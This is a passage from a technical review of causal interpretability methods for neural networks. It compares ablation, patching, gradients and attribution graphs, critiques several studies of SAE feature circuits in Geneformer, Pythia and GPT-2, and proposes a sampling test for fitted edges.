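Here *M* is the set of nodes between *u* and *d*. The change in *d* is the direct effect of *u*, so dividing it by the change in *u* gives the closest counterpart of a path coefficient. Marks and colleagues instead define the edge weight as the change in *m* when *d* takes the value *d*\*. Their weights therefore also depend on how much *d* affects the output, and an edge between two strongly connected features will have a weight of zero if the second feature does not affect the output.

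Repeating these runs for millions of features is too slow, so researchers often use gradients. The simplest approximation multiplies the slope of *m* at the original activation by the size of the change:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}} = \nabla_a m \,\big|_{a_{\text{clean}}}\,(a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}})$$

Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for every feature at once. The approximation fails where *m* is not linear in *a*. For example, if *m* is zero until *a* reaches 3 and then rises one for one, patching *a* from 2 to 5 has a true effect of 2, but the estimate is zero because the slope at 2 is zero. *Integrated gradients*, which averages the slope at points between the two values, gives 2.1 with ten points. Marks and colleagues found that the simple version was accurate for most SAE features but gave estimates that were too low in the earliest layers, so they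 used the averaged version.

*Attribution graphs* take direct effects from the weights. The output of an attention head, in the notation of Zhang and colleagues, is

$$\mathbf{h} = \big[\mathbf{A}(\mathbf{x}W_V)\big]W_O$$

where **A** contains the attention scores, which determine how much each position draws on the others. The scores depend on **x** in a nonlinear way, but if one fixes them at their values for a given prompt, the output is linear in **x**. Ameisen et al. (2025), at Anthropic, also replace the feed-forward networks with a *cross-layer transcoder*, a set of sparse features trained to reproduce the output of those networks. With the attention scores and rescaling factors fixed, the input to each feature is a weighted sum of earlier features' activations, plus terms for the tokens, the biases and whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce. The edge from a feature *s* to a feature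 *t* is then

$$a_s\,w_{s \to t}$$

The weight *w* acts as a path coefficient, and multiplying it by the activation $a_s$ gives the contribution on that prompt. No regression is involved, so common causes and near-copies don't distort the result. Even if A copies U exactly, a researcher can tell from the weights which of the two a later feature uses. However, the graph describes the replacement network, and it omits any influence a feature has by changing where a head attends, because the attention scores are fixed. Ameisen et al. therefore check their graphs with interventions on the original model.

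| Test | Quantity | Inputs | Value in a linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Total effect | One prompt, often averaged | Total effect × activation |
| Activation patching | Total effect | A pair of prompts | Total effect × difference in activation |
| Patching one path | Direct effect | A pair of prompts | Path coefficient × difference in activation |
| Gradients | Approximation to any of the above | One prompt or a pair | The same |
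| Attribution graph | Direct effect in a replacement network | One prompt | Path coefficient × activation |

If every common cause is recorded, a joint regression estimates the direct effect per unit change, as a weighted average over the prompts. A regression on one feature alone estimates something closer to the total effect, but it includes confounding. Raw ablation effects are total effects and are not scaled per unit change, so an accurate graph could look wrong if its coefficients are compared with them directly.

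### Co-activation and ablation in single-cell models

*Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Kendiukhov, 2026) compares edges found by ablation with co-activation statistics. The main model, Geneformer, is an 18-layer transformer that takes in a single cell's genes, ranked by activity, instead of words. Kendiukhov ablated 120 SAE features, 30 in each of four layers, and recorded the change in every feature in later layers over 200 cells. A separate graph connected features that were active together more often than expected by chance.

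Between 91% and 95% of the later features that responded to an ablation were also targets in the co-activation graph. Kendiukhov concludes that this validates both methods. However, the co-activation graph included almost every feature as a target:

| Layers | Features that responded to ablation | Share of these in the co-activation graph | Share of all 4,608 features in that graph |
|---|---|---|---|
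| 0 → 5 | 1,113 | 90.6% | 89.0% |
| 5 → 11 | 996 | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| 11 → 17 | 881 | 91.7% | 91.3% |

A random list of features would have had nearly the same overlap. The comparison also doesn't test whether the graphs agree on edges. Kendiukhov chose the features to ablate by how well they matched known biology, while the co-activation graph used source features that were often active. The two sets of source features had no members in common, so no edge could appear in both graphs. A feature counts as shared if ablating one source feature affects it and it is co-active with a different source feature.

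Balcells and colleagues did compare correlations with ablation effects for the same pairs of features, in GPT-2, and the relationship was weak.

Kendiukhov calls an edge inhibitory if ablating the source lowers the target, and reports that 80% of Geneformer's edges are inhibitory. In an SEM, a target that falls when its cause is removed has a positive path from that cause, so most of Geneformer's edges would have positive coefficients.

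A second paper, *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026), ablates every reasonably active feature in layer 5 of Geneformer, 4,065 in all, and measures the effects on features in layers 6, 11 and 17, which produces 1,393,850 edges. The paper describes this map as a 27-fold expansion of the earlier one, but the earlier map's 52,116 edges came from 120 features in four layers, not from layer 5 alone. The number of edges per feature hardly changed. In the first study, a layer-5 feature affected about 191 features in layer 6 and 62 in layer 17, and in the second it affected 171 and 63.

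In the exhaustive map, about 3.7% of all possible pairs between layers 5 and 6 have an edge. If 4% of the edges that a statistical method proposes between these layers pass the same ablation test, the method has done little better than picking pairs at random.

It also shows the danger of testing only features that people can label. Of the 20 features with the most edges, eight matched no known biological process, so the first study's selection rule would have left them out.

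An edge in these maps may reflect only a small change in the target. Kendiukhov divides the average change in the target by a standard deviation and keeps edges above 0.5 whose sign is the same in more than 70% of cells. If this is the standard deviation of the change itself, as the description of the procedure suggests, a tiny change that is nearly identical in every cell would count as a strong edge. The second study used only 20 cells per feature, so some of its edges may also be due to chance.

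Even a correct edge describes only the model, not the cell. In the first study, Kendiukhov compared predictions derived from the edges with experiments that suppress individual genes in real cells. The predictions gave the correct direction of change in 56.4% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Plural nouns in Pythia and five prompts in GPT-2

In language models, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, combine association and intervention on the same features. They studied how Pythia-70M, a language model with six layers, chooses between singular and plural verbs after phrases such as "The dogs in the park". They first kept features whose values clearly differed between singular and plural versions of a sentence. Then they set a feature to its value in the other version and measured how far a later feature moved:

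$$\text{strength} = \frac{\text{patched value} - \text{original value}}{\text{value in the other version} - \text{original value}}$$

A strength of 1 means that changing the earlier feature alone moves the later one all the way. For example, giving a plural-noun feature in the first layer its singular value moved a plural-verb feature in the last layer 75% of the way to its own singular value. This is a total effect, so Solinsky and Pakhomov also held the features in between at their normal values and removed any edge that didn't survive.

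Only some of the features that marked plural nouns affected the verb. For the others, regressing the verb on the feature would give a clear slope, but intervening on the feature would not change the verb.

The effects were also asymmetric. Removing one plural feature of the word embeddings from a plural subject moved the verb preference 64% of the way to the singular, but adding it to a singular subject moved it only 21% of the way to the plural. In a linear model the two figures would be equal. For one type of sentence the paper lists eight such features, and the effects of removing each one add up to 3.6 times the whole difference between singular and plural. Unless other features push strongly in the opposite direction, the effects must overlap, and no set of fixed coefficients would reproduce them.

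Gradients were unreliable for finding these features. On one type of sentence, a search of the 60 features with the strongest gradients missed two that had strong effects when Solinsky and Pakhomov changed them. On the larger models Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.1-8B, gradients missed important features in the embedding layer, so the researchers had to test every feature one at a time (16,384 and 32,768, respectively). A gradient-based graph used as the standard for judging a fitted SEM could therefore omit important features.

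In a LessWrong post, David reports a negative result from applying the gradient method of Marks and colleagues to GPT-2 Small. David tested whether the graph explained the next word on five prompts, such as "Make America Great". The most influential feature corresponded to the model's favoured word on only two of them, and the edges leading into these two features came from features whose meaning was unclear or irrelevant. Five prompts are few, and David judged whether the graphs made sense to a reader, not whether the edges predicted the effects of ablations, so the edges could be correct even if they explain little. David suspects that the problem is the use of separate SAEs for each layer, and that the cross-layer features of attribution graphs made Anthropic's later results easier to understand.

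### When interventions mislead

An intervention can give a feature a value it never normally has, or a normal value that never occurs alongside the other activations. In the earlier example where C is the absolute value of A, changing C alone always produces an impossible combination. The network's response to such a combination may be unrelated to how it handles text. Patching in a value from a real prompt, or using the feature's average instead of zero, makes extreme values less likely but doesn't guarantee a realistic combination.

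Solinsky and Pakhomov found a feature in Pythia that strongly promoted plural verbs when they set it to a high value at the end of phrases like "The man that the dogs see". On unaltered text, however, the feature's value followed the grammatical number of the nearer noun ("dogs") rather than that of the subject ("man"), so Pythia can't be using it to make the verb agree with the subject. The intervention alone would not have shown this. They now also require a feature's normal values to differ between the relevant contexts.

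The opposite error is to conclude from a weak ablation effect that a feature doesn't matter. Later layers can compensate for the loss, as in the self-repair that McGrath and colleagues observed. To measure this compensation, researchers can run the ablation twice, once normally and once with the later components held at their original outputs. The second run gives the direct effect, and subtracting the first run's effect from it gives the compensation.

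Redundancy can look like compensation. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-2 Small for the name-completion task indirect object identification (IOI). Some of its features were strongly active only when a particular name was the answer. Ablating one of them lowered the model's preference for its name by 0.67 on average, from a baseline of about 3.7, but the model was still right on 98% of prompts when fifteen were ablated together. The fifteen features accounted for only 31% of the variation in the activations, so the other features may have carried the names all along rather than compensating for the ablation.

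Ablating several features together can reveal such overlap. In Kendiukhov's exhaustive study, the effect of removing two related features together was on average 74% of the sum of their separate effects, and for three features it was 59%. In a linear model, the effects of features in the same layer would add up exactly. Part of the shortfall may be a floor effect, because once one ablation has reduced a target to zero, a second can't lower it further.

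Munigety also reports that the most selective features had the smallest effects, with a correlation of −0.56 between selectivity and ablation effect. With only ten features, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.88 to 0.11, so there may be no true relationship. Rewording the prompts cut the average ablation effect from 0.89 to 0.42, although the features remained strongly active. An effect measured on one kind of prompt is therefore a poor estimate of the effect on another, and a path coefficient fitted to mixed text may not describe the effect on either kind.

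Some SAE features match a concept but have no effect when ablated. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, built a toy network with known concepts and looked for SAE features whose directions matched them. Ablation had no effect for 2 of 22 matched features in a well-trained SAE and 17 of 22 in a poor one, because these features were never active when their concept was present. The same was true of one of seven matched features in GPT-2 Small.

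Bal traces some of these cases to pairs of concepts that the network stores in exactly opposite directions. An SAE activation can't be negative, so a single feature may be active for one concept and stay at zero for the other. Setting the feature to zero then changes nothing when the second concept is present. But adding or subtracting its direction can still change that concept strongly, so the network does use the direction. A researcher should therefore check that the source was active before counting a missing effect as evidence against an arrow.

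A large effect isn't conclusive without a control. Solinsky and Pakhomov removed each of 1,024 SAE features from the vector that an attention head uses to compute its attention weights. In 11.0% of cases, this weakened a connection between two other features by more than half. Removing random directions did so in 11.6% of cases, so the large effects weren't specific to SAE features.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

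Interventions can also support several explanations of the same behaviour. Méloux et al. (2025) searched small networks exhaustively and found that many circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations.

When two components are redundant, ablating them one at a time can make both look unimportant even though the output depends on them. Suppose A and B carry the same signal and the output is on if either is on. A circuit with only A reproduces the behaviour, and so does one with only B, so ablating either alone has no effect.

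Marks and colleagues use two measures that help here. *Faithfulness* is the share of the model's performance that remains when every node outside the circuit *C* is fixed at its average:

$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where *m*(∅) is the performance with all nodes fixed. *Completeness* applies the same formula to everything except the circuit, so a complete circuit should leave a value near zero. In the example, the circuit with only A is perfectly faithful but fails on completeness, because B can still do the job without it. The circuit with both passes.

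In Pythia-70M, feature circuits of about 100 nodes accounted for most of the performance on choosing the right verb, while neuron circuits needed about 1,500 nodes to explain half. Faithfulness and completeness are both measured by removing nodes, without changing the arrows between them. Two graphs with the same nodes but completely different arrows would get the same scores, so a good score is no evidence for a fitted path.

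This ambiguity differs from that of equivalent SEMs. Two equivalent SEMs with opposite arrows predict different results for an experiment. The circuit with only A and the circuit with only B are both parts of a network whose weights are fully known, and the open question is which part to call the explanation. This is a reason to test the individual arrows as well as whether the whole graph reproduces a behaviour.

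### A sampling test for fitted edges

Covariances are cheap to compute for every pair of features and interventions are not, so it makes sense to use covariances to propose edges and interventions to test a random sample of them. The sample has to include pairs that the method rejected. Otherwise the test can show how many proposed edges are real, but not how many real edges the method missed. A reasonable procedure would be:

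1. Fit the graph on one set of prompts, using the order of computation, and fix the list of proposed edges before running any intervention.
2. Draw source features at random, without regard to whether they have a clear label.
3. On new prompts where the source is active, change it to a value that it has on another prompt. Hold the recorded features in between at their original values, and record the change in every later feature.
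4. Repeat with random directions of the same length, and count an effect only if it is larger than these usually produce.
5. Compare each measured change with the fitted coefficient times the change in the source, including its sign, for proposed and rejected pairs alike.

Suppose two adjacent layers have 4,608 features each, which makes about 21 million pairs, and a method proposes 20,000 edges. The researcher tests 200 of them and finds that 160 are real, so about 16,000 of the proposed edges should be. That looks excellent. But if 2 of 200 rejected pairs also turn out to have an effect, this implies roughly 212,000 missed edges, and the method has found only 7% of the real ones. (With just two cases the estimate is rough, and the true share could be anywhere from about 2% to 38%.)

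Testing many more rejected pairs takes little computation, because changing one source shows its effect on all later features at once. Changing 100 sources on 200 prompts each takes 20,000 altered runs and covers 460,800 pairs. For comparison, Kendiukhov's first Geneformer experiment needed 24,776 runs and took seven and a half hours on an Apple computer. But pairs that share a source aren't independent, so precision depends more on the number of sources than on the number of pairs.

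Another useful baseline is a set of rejected pairs whose features are active as often as those in the proposed edges. Frequently active features have more chances both to correlate and to respond to an intervention, so a method could beat randomly chosen pairs just by favouring them.
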